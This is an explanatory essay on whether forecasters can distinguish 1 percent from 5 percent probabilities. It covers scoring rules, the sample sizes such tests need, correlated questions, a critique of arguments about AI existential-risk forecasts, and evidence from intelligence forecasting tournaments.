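# Calibration and discrimination of small probabilities: can forecasters tell 1 percent from 5 percent?

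## What it means for a small probability to be right

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100 percent that someone assigns to an event before knowing whether it happens. Weather services publish such forecasts every day, and bookmakers, insurers and intelligence analysts produce them too. Many of the events people most want forecast are unlikely, such as a war this year or the failure of a large bank, so the forecast is often a single-digit percentage. If a forecaster gives one event a 1 percent chance and another a 5 percent chance, probably neither will happen. Both forecasts will then look fine, so it is not obvious that the difference between them means much, or whether anyone could check it.

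The difference between 1 percent and 5 percent matters for decisions. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million at 1 percent and $50 million at 5 percent. A safeguard that costs $20 million and removes the danger is therefore worth buying at 5 percent but not at 1 percent.

Many professionals doubt that anyone can judge probabilities so finely. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) quotes a leading intelligence textbook by Mark Lowenthal, who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The paper also describes the scale that accompanied a US intelligence assessment of January 2017. The scale groups fourteen verbal terms into seven equal segments, each about 14 percentage points wide, so the same terms cover a 1 percent risk and a 5 percent risk.

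### Terms and scores

Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. One percent is odds of 1 to 99, and 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. Going from 1 to 5 percent multiplies the odds by 5.2, while the same four-point increase from 50 to 54 percent multiplies them by only 1.17. On the standard view of personal probability, as Dawid (2014) explains in *On Individual Risk*, a person's probability simply describes the odds at which they would bet. Someone who gives an event a 1 percent probability should think it fair to risk $1 to win $99 if the event happens.

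The base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. If 4 of 200 comparable governments fell within a year, the base rate is 2 percent. (Someone has to decide what counts as comparable, and that will cause trouble below.)

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities, so that about 5 of every 100 events called 5 percent likely occur. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that are more likely. A forecaster whose "5 percent" events happen 4 times in 100 and whose "1 percent" events happen 2 times in 100 has some discrimination, but the first group happens only twice as often as the second, rather than five times as often as forecast.

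The two scores in common use are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 5 percent scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does, while a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 or 0.9801. Some tournaments add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the best possible score is zero and all others are negative. If the event happens, a forecast of 5 percent scores −3.0 and a forecast of 1 percent scores −4.6. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that a forecast of 0 percent would score minus infinity in that case.

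Both scores are "proper": forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize errors in the tail, the stretch of the scale close to 0 or 100 percent. Suppose that events happen 1 time in 100 and a forecaster says 5 percent. The average Brier penalty for this error is 0.0016 per question, the same as for saying 54 percent when 50 is right. The log penalty is nearly eight times as large for the tail error as for the one in the middle. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the general rule that the Brier penalty for a small error is the same everywhere on the scale, while the log penalty grows towards both ends. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives a similar reason for using log scores, since one of its goals is to forecast consequential tail events.

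### Right on average, and empty

Suppose a forecaster calls 100 events 1 percent likely and another 100 events 5 percent likely, and 3 percent happen in each group. We assume these frequencies aren't due to luck; how many events it takes to rule out luck is a separate problem. The average forecast matches the overall frequency of 3 percent, so the forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average. But the forecaster hasn't separated more likely events from less likely ones. A forecast of 3 percent for every event would have been just as informative and, unlike the 1 and 5 percent forecasts, would have been calibrated.

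The table compares these two with a forecaster whose 1 percent and 5 percent forecasts are exactly right, and with another who sorts events equally well but states double the correct probability for each.

| Stated probabilities (100 events each) | Events that happen | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 3 and 3 | 0.0295 | −0.144 |
| 3% and 3% | 3 and 3 | 0.0291 | −0.135 |
| 1% and 5% | 1 and 5 | 0.0287 | −0.127 |
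| 2% and 10% | 1 and 5 | 0.0300 | −0.137 |

The Brier differences are tiny. The forecaster who doubles every probability gets a worse Brier score than the one whose 1s and 5s don't separate less likely events from more likely ones, even though the doubler does separate them. (The log score reverses this ranking.) A client would much rather have the doubler, because halving the doubler's numbers makes them perfect, while no formula can make the other forecaster's numbers informative.

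The Brier score can be taken apart to show what is going on. Write f for the share of all events that happen. For each group of events that got the same forecast, write q for that forecast and g for the share of the group that happens. Then

Brier score = f(1 − f) − average of (g − f)² + average of (q − g)²

where the averages weight each group by its size. The opening term is what a forecaster gets by always stating the overall frequency, here 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. The term after the minus sign measures discrimination, and the last one miscalibration. For the empty 1s and 5s, discrimination is zero and miscalibration is 0.02², or 0.0004, which gives 0.0295. For the exact 1s and 5s it is the other way round, and the score falls to 0.0287. The doubler earns the same 0.0004 for discrimination but pays 0.0013 for miscalibration.

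Because the discrimination term squares the gap, it gives full credit to a forecaster who has the two probabilities backwards, whose "1 percent" events happen 5 times in 100 and whose "5 percent" events happen once. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, hint at this when they define discrimination as assigning "larger (or different)" probabilities to events that happen. Testing whether a forecaster's "5 percent" events happen more often than their "1 percent" events therefore requires checking the direction of the gap as well as its size.

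Calibration alone is therefore easy to achieve. In Dawid's example, it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50 percent every evening, while another has a crystal ball and always says 0 or 100 percent, correctly. Both are perfectly calibrated. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, grants that a forecaster who only repeats the base rate is also calibrated, and adds that finer forecasts let people fit their decisions to their own stakes.

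Suppose each of the 200 events threatens a separate loss of $1 billion, and a client buys the $20 million safeguard whenever the forecast is above 2 percent. With the exact 1s and 5s, the client spends $2 billion protecting against 100 events and suffers one loss among the others, for a total of $3 billion. With 3 percent throughout, the client protects against all 200 events for $4 billion. With the empty 1s and 5s, the client again spends $2 billion on protection but suffers three losses where the forecast implied one, for a total of $5 billion. Compared with forecasting 3 percent throughout, the true distinction saves $1 billion and the false one adds $1 billion. Höltgen proves more generally that expected losses add up to the actual total if the forecasts are calibrated separately within each group of events that carry the same stakes. Being right on average over all 200 events is not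 enough, because the client protects against only one half of them.

### Three claims that people confuse

Saying that a forecaster "can tell 1 percent from 5 percent" may mean that events given 1 percent and events given 5 percent happen at different rates on average, that the forecaster can tell which of two particular unlikely events is more likely, or that the probability given for one particular event is right. These claims need different evidence, and the last may be impossible to test.

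To test whether events forecast at 1 percent and at 5 percent happen at different rates, we can group them by forecast, wait for the outcomes, and compare the share of each group that happened. The result describes the groups, not any single event.

Ranking two events is harder, because a forecaster can separate the piles by something trivial, such as how long each question stays open. Suppose that governments of a certain kind fall at a steady rate, and that a forecaster gives 1 percent to every question that closes in a week and 5 percent to every question that closes in five weeks. Both piles may be perfectly calibrated, yet the forecaster has no basis for saying which of two governments is more likely to fall by the same date. Dawid proposes requiring calibration within subsets as well, including subsets that the tester picks using information the forecaster had. In the rain example,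 checking only the odd-numbered days shows that the forecaster who always says 50 percent is miscalibrated on those days.

To test whether a forecaster can tell 1 percent from 5 percent, one could pair events of the same kind with the same deadline, one forecast at 1 percent and the other at 5 percent, and look at the pairs in which exactly one event happened. If the probabilities are exact and the events independent, the 5 percent event will be the one that happened in about 84 of 100 such pairs. If the forecasts don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, that figure will be about 50. Only about 6 in 100 of all the pairs would be usable, because in nearly all the rest neither event happens.

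If an event called 1 percent likely happens, the forecaster may have been badly wrong, or right and unlucky. Even a long record of forecasts does not settle whether the probability for that one event was right. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a paper on what algorithmic risk scores mean, points out that outcomes alone cannot even show whether the underlying probabilities were fractions or all zeros and ones. If five events in a hundred happen, each of the hundred may have had a 5 percent chance, or those five may have been certain and the rest impossible.

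A probability based on how often an event happens in similar cases depends on which similarities count. Angelina Jolie wrote that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid traces the figure to a testing company's statement that people with a mutation in either of two genes have risks of up to 87 percent by age 70. That figure describes a group, and the frequency changes as the group narrows to people who share her age, family history and habits. With enough details, the group contains only Jolie. Dawid sees no good reason to expect the frequency to stabilize as the group narrows, and little evidence that it does.

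Höltgen's answer seems the sensible one. A probability is the output of a method, which consists of a choice of what to take into account and a rule for turning that into a number, and we can test the method. If it has done well on many events, that is some reason to trust its next number. Höltgen admits that this reason is weak where it matters most, because someone with only a few grave decisions to make cannot safely assume that the forecasts will be calibrated on so small a set.

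Some writers go further and deny that one-off events have probabilities at all. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) traces this view to Mill and Keynes, and gives the reply that every event is in some way unique. The objection applies equally to large probabilities such as Jolie's 87 percent, so people who accept that figure as useful cannot reject a 1 percent forecast merely because it concerns a single case.

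### 99 against 95 percent

An event with a 1 percent chance of happening has a 99 percent chance of not happening, so telling 99 percent from 95 percent is the same problem as telling 1 percent from 5 percent. The odds differ by a factor of 5.2 in both cases, and MacKay notes that swapping "true" and "false" throughout does not change the Brier or log score. An analyst can therefore negate the questions with forecasts of 99 and 95 percent and count them with the 1 and 5 percent forecasts, respectively.

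The symmetry is mathematical, and people may well answer "will it happen?" and "will it fail to happen?" differently. Not every scoring rule has this symmetry either. For forecasting something like an earthquake, MacKay describes a proper score equal to 1 minus the stated probability, plus the natural logarithm of that probability if the earthquake happens. Under this rule, a forecaster who says 5 percent instead of 1 percent scores 0.04 lower if there is no earthquake and about 1.57 higher if there is one.

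### Where the forecasts come from

Testing small probabilities takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and a few projects have supplied most of them. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, sponsored four yearly tournaments in which five university teams forecast world politics. One team was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It collected probabilities from thousands of volunteers on over 500 events, and IARPA (2017) later published the team's data. Teams updated their forecasts daily, and Merkle and Hartman explain that IARPA averaged each question's daily Brier scores before averaging across questions, so that a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week.

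The project originally selected the top 2 percent of its participants each year as superforecasters and put them in elite teams, as Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) describe in *How generalizable is good judgment?* The name now also covers people with a similar record elsewhere.

Metaculus publishes questions with fixed rules for resolving them and combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that these users buy no shares and stake no money, unlike traders on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. A typical contract on those markets pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a probability of roughly 5 percent. Friedman and colleagues point out that a trade mainly shows that the trader thinks the true probability is above or below the market price, which gives an analyst less information than a stated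 probability would.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the probability of catastrophes from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes, and tried to change each other's minds. Some of the questions have deadlines as late as 2100, so nobody will be able to score those forecasts against outcomes for decades.

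## How many resolved questions the test needs

Small probabilities are hard to check because a good forecast differs only slightly from a poor one, while luck affects scores a lot. The size of that difference and the effect of luck can both be calculated, and together they determine how many questions a test needs.

### What a mistake costs

Saying 5 percent for events that each have a 1 percent chance worsens a forecaster's Brier score by an average of 0.0016 per question and their log score by 0.025. Saying 0.2 percent, which is too low by the same factor, worsens the Brier score by only 0.00006 and the log score by 0.008.

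These figures come from two formulas. Write p for the true chance and q for the stated probability. Then

expected Brier loss = (q − p)²

expected log loss = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Brier loss depends on the distance between the forecast and the true probability, and 5 percent is five times as far from 1 percent as 0.2 percent is. The log loss depends more on the ratio, but it is also larger for 5 percent than for 0.2 percent. Suppose 100 events each have a 1 percent chance and one happens. Compared with a forecaster who says 1 percent, one who says 5 percent loses 0.041 on each of the 99 events that don't happen, about 4.1 in all, and gains 1.6 on the one that does, for a net loss of 2.5. A forecaster who says 0.2 percent gains 0.008 on each of the 99, about 0.8 in all, and loses 1.6 on the one that happens, for a net loss of 0.8.

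Forecasters who overestimate small probabilities lose a few points on nearly every question, while those who underestimate them usually gain points and occasionally lose many. If 50 independent events each have a 1 percent chance, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them happens, and a forecaster who said 0.2 percent then outscores one who correctly said 1 percent.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true chance. If the true chance is 1 percent, for example, a forecast of zero beats one of 2.1 percent. The log score reverses that ranking because its penalty is infinite if the event happens after a forecast of zero. Partly for this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends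 log scoring for tournaments on extinction-level risks.

### Counting the questions

The simplest test ignores scores and counts events. Collect n independent questions that a forecaster called 1 percent likely, and ask whether the true rate could be 5 percent. If every event has chance p, the number that happen follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

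We need a cut-off number of events that a 1 percent rate seldom reaches and a 5 percent rate usually does. By convention, "seldom" means at most 5 percent of the time and "usually" means at least 80 percent, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The smallest sample that meets both conditions is 110 questions, with a cut-off of four events. Four or more events happen 2.5 percent of the time if the true rate is 1 percent, and 81 percent of the time if it is 5 percent. If we instead presume that the rate is 5 percent unless the outcomes show it to be 1 percent, we need 124 questions, and two or fewer events would show a 1 percent rate.

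The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of rates, always presuming the lower one.

| Rates to separate | Independent questions needed | Expected events at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 110 | 5.5 |
| 1% and 2% | 800 to 900 | 16 to 18 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 300 | 3 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 |
| 0.0001% and 0.001% | 300,000 | 3 |

As the last column shows, detecting a tenfold difference takes about three expected events, however rare the events are, and detecting a twofold difference takes 16 or more. Fudenberg and He (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, prove a general result of this kind for an observer comparing two events that may both be arbitrarily rare. Under mild conditions on the observer's starting beliefs, the number of trials multiplied by the chance of the event has to be large enough. This is why an ordinary forecasting tournament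 can distinguish 1 percent from 5 percent, but not one in a million from one in 100,000.

The figure of 110 is a minimum because it comes from comparing one group of forecasts with a fixed rate. A test of discrimination has to compare a forecaster's "1 percent" events with the same forecaster's "5 percent" events, and luck affects both groups. Of the matched pairs described earlier, only those in which exactly one event happened are usable, which is about 6 in 100. Thirteen usable pairs are enough if the "5 percent" event is the one that happened in at least ten of them. Getting 13 usable pairs takes about 220 pairs, or 440 questions.

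The calculation also assumes that one of the two rates is exactly right. Serafini and colleagues avoid this assumption by calculating a confidence interval for the difference in expected score, and they prefer one forecast only if the whole interval is on its side of zero. In their example, one forecast gives each of 10,000 map cells a probability of 0.1 percent, and the other gives each cell a third of that. Even if 0.1 percent is correct, their test is inconclusive 70 percent of the time with the log score and 79 percent with the Brier score. The simpler test, which assumes one forecast is exactly right, would detect the higher rate nearly four times in five. The stricter test needs roughly 400 to 700 questions to distinguish 1 percent from 5 percent.

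### When nothing happens

A group of forecasts with small probabilities often produces no events. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states that if none of the n participants in a drug trial suffers a given harm, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of that harm is 3/n.

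Sixty questions without an event thus put the rate below about 5 percent, 300 put it below 1 percent, and 3,000 put it below 0.1 percent. A forecaster who has called 60 events 1 percent likely and seen none of them happen has good evidence against a rate of 5 percent, but hardly any for choosing 1 percent over 0.1 percent.

The bound is a ceiling, but readers can easily mistake it for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that nobody saw in the trials but doctors reported once the drug was on sale. Some of these side effects then look more common than they are because the trials were small.

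### Luck that two forecasters share

Comparing two forecasters is much easier if they answer the same questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) splits the expected Brier score on a question into p(1 − p), where p is the event's true probability, and (q − p)², where q is the forecast. The first term is the same for everyone. A surprising event worsens both forecasters' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of this shared luck. MacKay gives the variance of the difference as 4p(1 − p)(q′ − q)² per question, where q′ is the second forecaster's forecast, so the variance shrinks as the two forecasts get closer.

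When probabilities are small, the test needs far fewer questions if both forecasters answer the same ones. Suppose every event has a 1 percent chance, and one forecaster says 1 percent while the other says 5 percent. On shared questions, about 100 are enough to give the correct forecaster a 95 percent chance of having the better Brier score. If they answer separate sets, each needs about 18,500 questions for the same chance, because the expected difference in their scores is only 0.0016, and a few more events in one set than in the other can outweigh it.

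Real tournaments also mix small probabilities with ordinary ones, which dilutes the effect of tail errors on the overall score. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating. The smallest change detectable with 80 percent power was between 0.023 and 0.061 in log score, depending on the set-up. Forecasting 5 percent on every question when the true probability is 1 percent worsens the expected log score by 0.025, which is near the bottom of that range. If only a tenth of the questions have such small probabilities, the average loss is 0.0025, and an overall score is very unlikely to reveal it. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, estimates that detecting edges over the market of 0.003 to 0.008 takes 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

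Picking the best forecaster out of a crowd is harder still. In Aldous's simulations of 100-question tournaments, a contestant whose probabilities are typically off by 5 percentage points has a 77 percent chance of beating one who is typically off by 10. But when 300 contestants have typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner is most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestant never wins. The most accurate contestants give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same scores, while some of the many less accurate ones score better because their errors happen to fall in the direction of the outcomes. Aldous notes that the model treats contestants' errors as independent, which is unrealistic for people who read the same news. Even so, a high place on one leaderboard is weak evidence of how accurate someone's forecasts below 5 percent are.

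### Questions that move together

All of these sample sizes assume independent questions. If every pair among N outcomes has correlation ρ, the N outcomes carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) applies this formula to match formats in professional esports, and notes that the result can never exceed 1/ρ, however large N becomes.

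Even a correlation that looks negligible can greatly reduce how much a set of questions about rare events tells us. If two events each have a 1 percent chance and their correlation is 0.01, learning that one has happened raises the chance of the other to about 2 percent. If every pair of events has this correlation, 110 questions give only as much information as 53 independent ones, and no number of questions can give more than 100 independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.05, the 110 questions are equivalent to 17 independent ones.

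Correlation between every pair of questions is the worst case. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* cautions that its data do not show whether trials far apart are as correlated as neighbouring ones. Forecasting questions more often come in clusters, such as ten questions about the same war. Suppose there are 30 clusters of ten questions, with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster and none between clusters. The 300 questions then give about as much information as 81 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives standard error formulas that account for such clusters.

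Many published comparisons make no such allowance. *ForecastBench* (2024), which ranks AI systems by their forecasts, assumes that questions are independent. It acknowledges that this could overstate its confidence, but suggests that the variety of its topics reduces the problem somewhat. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends questions that are as uncorrelated as possible, partly to limit how much a forecaster can gain from luck on linked outcomes. Variety probably helps less with low-probability questions, because one pandemic or financial crash can cause unlikely events in many fields at once.

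Repeated updates inflate the sample most. A forecaster who says 1 percent every day for 100 days about the same question has made 100 forecasts of one outcome. If the event doesn't happen, an analyst who counts them as 100 successes has inflated the sample a hundredfold. Splitting a question into shorter periods doesn't help much either. Replacing one yearly question about a coup with twelve monthly ones gives twelve outcomes instead of one, but the expected number of coups stays the same, and that number determines how much the test can show.

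### Can anyone detect an inflated tail?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the strongest claim that such tests are hopeless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster could overestimate rare risks by orders of magnitude and still have an excellent track record.

Their thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G, who forecast two different sets of events. In both sets the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know every one of them. F always states the true chance. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They conclude that each forecaster must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there is a 95 percent chance that F has the better score.

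G's floor is ε, here 0.01. F and G follow different rules only for the fraction ε of events whose true chance is below the floor. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε in log score and ε² in Brier score, so its average over all events is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck contributes a variance of about 0.1 per forecast, so the average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For this to be smaller than the advantage, N must be of order 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which is a hundred million and a trillion when ε is 0.01.

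The argument follows from its assumptions. With the constants included, the required numbers of questions are about two billion and two trillion, so the published figures are too low. But nearly all of the difficulty arises because F and G answer different questions and because 99 percent of the questions have nothing to do with the tail.

Now let them answer the same questions. Wherever the true chance is above 1 percent, F and G say the same thing and get the same score, so those questions add no noise at all. The requirement falls to around 100,000 questions with either score. Next, drop the questions on which they agree. The tester doesn't need to know any true chances to do this, only the two sets of forecasts. What remains is a set of events with true chances spread evenly between 0 and ε. On these, F's average advantage in log score is about ε/4 and the variance of the difference is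 also about ε/4. For a 95 percent chance that F comes out ahead, the number of questions has to be

1.645² × variance / advantage² ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε ≈ 1,100

For the Brier score, the advantage is about ε²/3 and the variance about ε³/3, so the test needs 2.7 × 3/ε questions, or about 800. These figures are rough, because a thousand such questions will produce only about five events. The enormous gap between the two scores also disappears. It arose because luck on irrelevant questions added noise that was large relative to the Brier score's smaller advantage.

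Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If G gives a 1 percent chance to events whose true chance is one in a million, then by the rule of three, about 300 independent questions on which nothing happens are enough to reveal the error, and no comparison with F is needed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in concluding that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". An overall tournament score will not reveal it, but a test designed to look for it can do so with somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand questions.

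Two parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still hold. First, the number of questions required grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the test needs about 100,000 questions if G's floor is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, and about ten million if it is one in a million. Nobody will ever collect that many, so outcomes can't distinguish very small probabilities from one another. Second, the test needs a set of comparable questions, and there is none for a unique event such as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who puts extinction from AI at 1 percent and another who puts it at one in a million. A thousand resolved questions on elections and wars could show that the first forecaster inflates small probabilities on those subjects, but they wouldn't test whether the forecaster does the same for extinction. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager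 at Metaculus, suggests tracking who is repeatedly wrong about nearer-term developments in AI, but does not address the argument about sample size.

When a forecaster is unsure of the true chance, proper scores such as Brier and log reward reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent gets the best expected score by reporting 5.05 percent. That looks high to a reader who expected the midpoint in ratio terms, 1 percent, but if the forecaster's uncertainty is justified, about 5 percent of such events will happen, so the report is calibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that proper scores reward reporting the mean, but they overstate the incentive to report high numbers. They argue that an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of the plausible range because a forecast of zero risks an infinite log penalty.

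### Judging forecasters only by what happened

People seldom use any of these tests in public debate. They usually judge forecasts after a disaster, by looking for whoever gave it the highest probability. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if only disasters prompt an evaluation, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy and skilled forecasters look incompetent.

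Suppose 1,000 independent events each have a 1 percent chance, and ten happen. One forecaster said 1 percent every time and another said 50 percent. Over all 1,000 events, the first forecaster's average log score is −0.056, which is better than the second's −0.69. Scoring only the ten events that happened would reverse the ranking, because the first forecaster averages −4.6 on those and the second still averages −0.69.

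Lerch and colleagues find the same reversal in simulations with forecasts of a continuous quantity. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" adds a large constant to every forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error is about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. In the cases where the outcome was among the highest 5 percent, the extremist's error is smaller, 1.61 against 2.12. The reversal occurs when events are hard to predict and disappears when the available information is good enough.

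The paper's leading examples are the economists whom journalists celebrated for predicting the 2008 financial crisis and the scientists tried after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and the scientists were cleared only in 2015. Serafini and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the days before the earthquake, the chance of a shock above magnitude 5.5 in the area was around 0.1 percent. If that estimate was right, about 1 in every 1,000 such situations ends in a large earthquake, so this one earthquake is very weak evidence against the estimate.

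Forecasters who expect this treatment have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that an inflated forecast brings them great credit if the event occurs and does them no harm if it doesn't, because nobody checks. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, attribute the problem to weighting some outcomes more than others in the evaluation, which distorts the incentives of any proper score.

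Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by forecast instead of by outcome. A test of someone's 1 percent forecasts must therefore include everything that person called 1 percent likely, and most of the evidence will be forgotten events that never happened. Lerch and colleagues also examine proper scores designed to give extra weight to extremes, but in their simulations the ordinary log score generally detected differences between forecasters at least as well.

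## Whether skilled forecasters' extreme numbers carry information

The IARPA tournaments produced enough forecasts to test small probabilities directly. If a forecaster's lowest numbers carry information, blurring them should make the forecaster's scores worse. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts about 380 yes-or-no questions. The forecasts came from 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project, each of whom had made at least 25 in a year. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed.

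Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. The lowest range runs from 0 to 14 percent, so forecasts of 0, 1, 5 and 12 percent all became about 7 percent. The table shows how this affected the scores of forecasts in that range.

| Group | Brier score, average change | Brier score, median change | Log score, average change | Log score, median change |
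|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 86% worse | 32% worse | 70% worse | 55% worse |
| All forecasters | 3% worse | 0.5% better | 1% better | 7.5% better |

Nineteen percent of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent. A single miss among them would have had an infinite log penalty, so Friedman and colleagues changed these forecasts to 1 and 99 percent before calculating log scores.

On the median question, superforecasters' low forecasts were clearly better than a flat forecast of 7 percent, while those of forecasters in general were slightly worse. This is good evidence that very low forecasts should be taken seriously from some people but not from most.

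The 86 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it is an average of percentage changes on separate questions, which can be enormous when the original score was nearly perfect. If an event doesn't happen, changing a forecast from 1 to 7.1 percent raises the Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.0051, a 5,000 percent increase. If the event does happen, the same change lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.86, only a 12 percent improvement. A few questions on which superforecasters were almost certain, and right, can therefore dominate the average.

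The median has a different weakness. Suppose someone says 1 percent for events that happen 10 percent of the time. Rounding up to 7 percent would improve their total score but hurt on the 90 questions out of 100 where the event doesn't happen, so the median question would show a loss. This probably affects the results in an earlier draft of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), which covers 288 questions and treats the two ends of the scale separately. At the low end, the median loss from rounding was 25 percent for all forecasters and 79 percent for superforecasters.

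The published version counts every question from both sides. Someone who gave a 99 percent chance to a coup that never happened also gave a 1 percent chance to "no coup", the actual outcome. This puts the confident mistakes on a question in the same range as the confident successes, and the median loss for forecasters in general disappears, though the published version also has more questions, which may explain part of the change. Counting both sides also makes the results for 0 to 14 percent and for 86 to 100 percent identical by construction, so they shouldn't count as two findings.

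### One against seven, but not one against five

The rounding test compares a forecaster's low numbers with 7 percent. For a group of events all forecast at 1 percent, changing the forecast to 7.1 percent adds 0.005 to the Brier score for each event that doesn't happen and subtracts 0.118 for each one that does. One event that happens therefore offsets about 24 that don't, so rounding worsens the group's Brier score only if fewer than about 4 percent of the events happen, which is halfway between the two forecasts. With the log score, one event that happens offsets about 31 that don't, and the break-even rate is about 3 percent.

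The superforecasters' losses suggest that the events they put close to zero happened less than 3 or 4 percent of the time. A true rate of 1, 2 or 3 percent would have produced a loss in Brier score. The log score gives weaker support, because the average loss of 70 percent is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss of 55 percent is. A few confident misses can cancel many small gains under that score.

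The rounding test also doesn't separate calibration from discrimination. Suppose a forecaster says 2 percent for every unlikely event, and 2 percent of them happen. This forecaster can't tell any of the events apart, yet changing all the forecasts to 7.1 percent worsens the overall Brier score by about 13 percent, because 7.1 percent is too high for the group. The same change would worsen the score of a forecaster whose 1s and 5s are exactly right, in equal numbers, by only about 7 percent, so the forecaster with no discrimination would do better on the test.

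A fairer comparison would replace each low forecast with the average of the forecasts in its range, which removes the distinctions between them without changing their general level. Friedman and colleagues did something close to this. They repeated the analysis using the average of the actual responses in each range instead of the midpoint, and report in a note that their findings held up. However, they do not give a separate figure for the lowest range, which is the relevant one here. Even that figure might not have shown whether forecasters can tell 1 percent from 5 percent, because replacing perfect forecasts of 1 and 5 percent with 3 percent worsens the Brier score by just 1.4 percent.

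The narrowest test, in the 2015 draft, uses the ranges that US intelligence adopted that year. The lowest range ends at 5 percent, so rounding moves both 1 percent and 5 percent towards the middle of a much smaller interval. Rounding made superforecasters' forecasts worse by 0.4 percent at the median and 27 percent on average. These two figures exclude one question on which all the superforecasters correctly said zero. Rounding improved the forecasts of forecasters in general by 3.6 percent at the median and 2.2 percent on average. None of these four changes was statistically significant.

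The 0.4 percent is what one would expect whether or not superforecasters could tell 1 percent from 5 percent, so it isn't good evidence that their distinctions run out somewhere below 5 percent. Even a forecaster with perfect 1s and 5s would lose only about 1.5 percent of their overall Brier score from this rounding, and 288 questions, only some of which attracted such low forecasts, are too few to detect a loss of that size reliably.

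### Easy calls just before the deadline

One objection is that many extreme forecasts are easy. If a question asks whether a president will leave office by 31 March, and on 25 March nobody has heard of any trouble, anyone can say 1 percent. Friedman and colleagues call a forecast a "lay-up" if it was at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent and was made within two weeks of the question's closing. They count 109,240 of these, or 12 percent of the total.

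Lay-ups can't fully explain why forecasters so readily said 0 or 100 percent. If 19 percent of the forecasts were at exactly 0 or 100, there were about 169,000 of these, far more than the number of lay-ups. So more than 50,000 forecasts of 0 or 100 percent must have been made over two weeks before the deadline.

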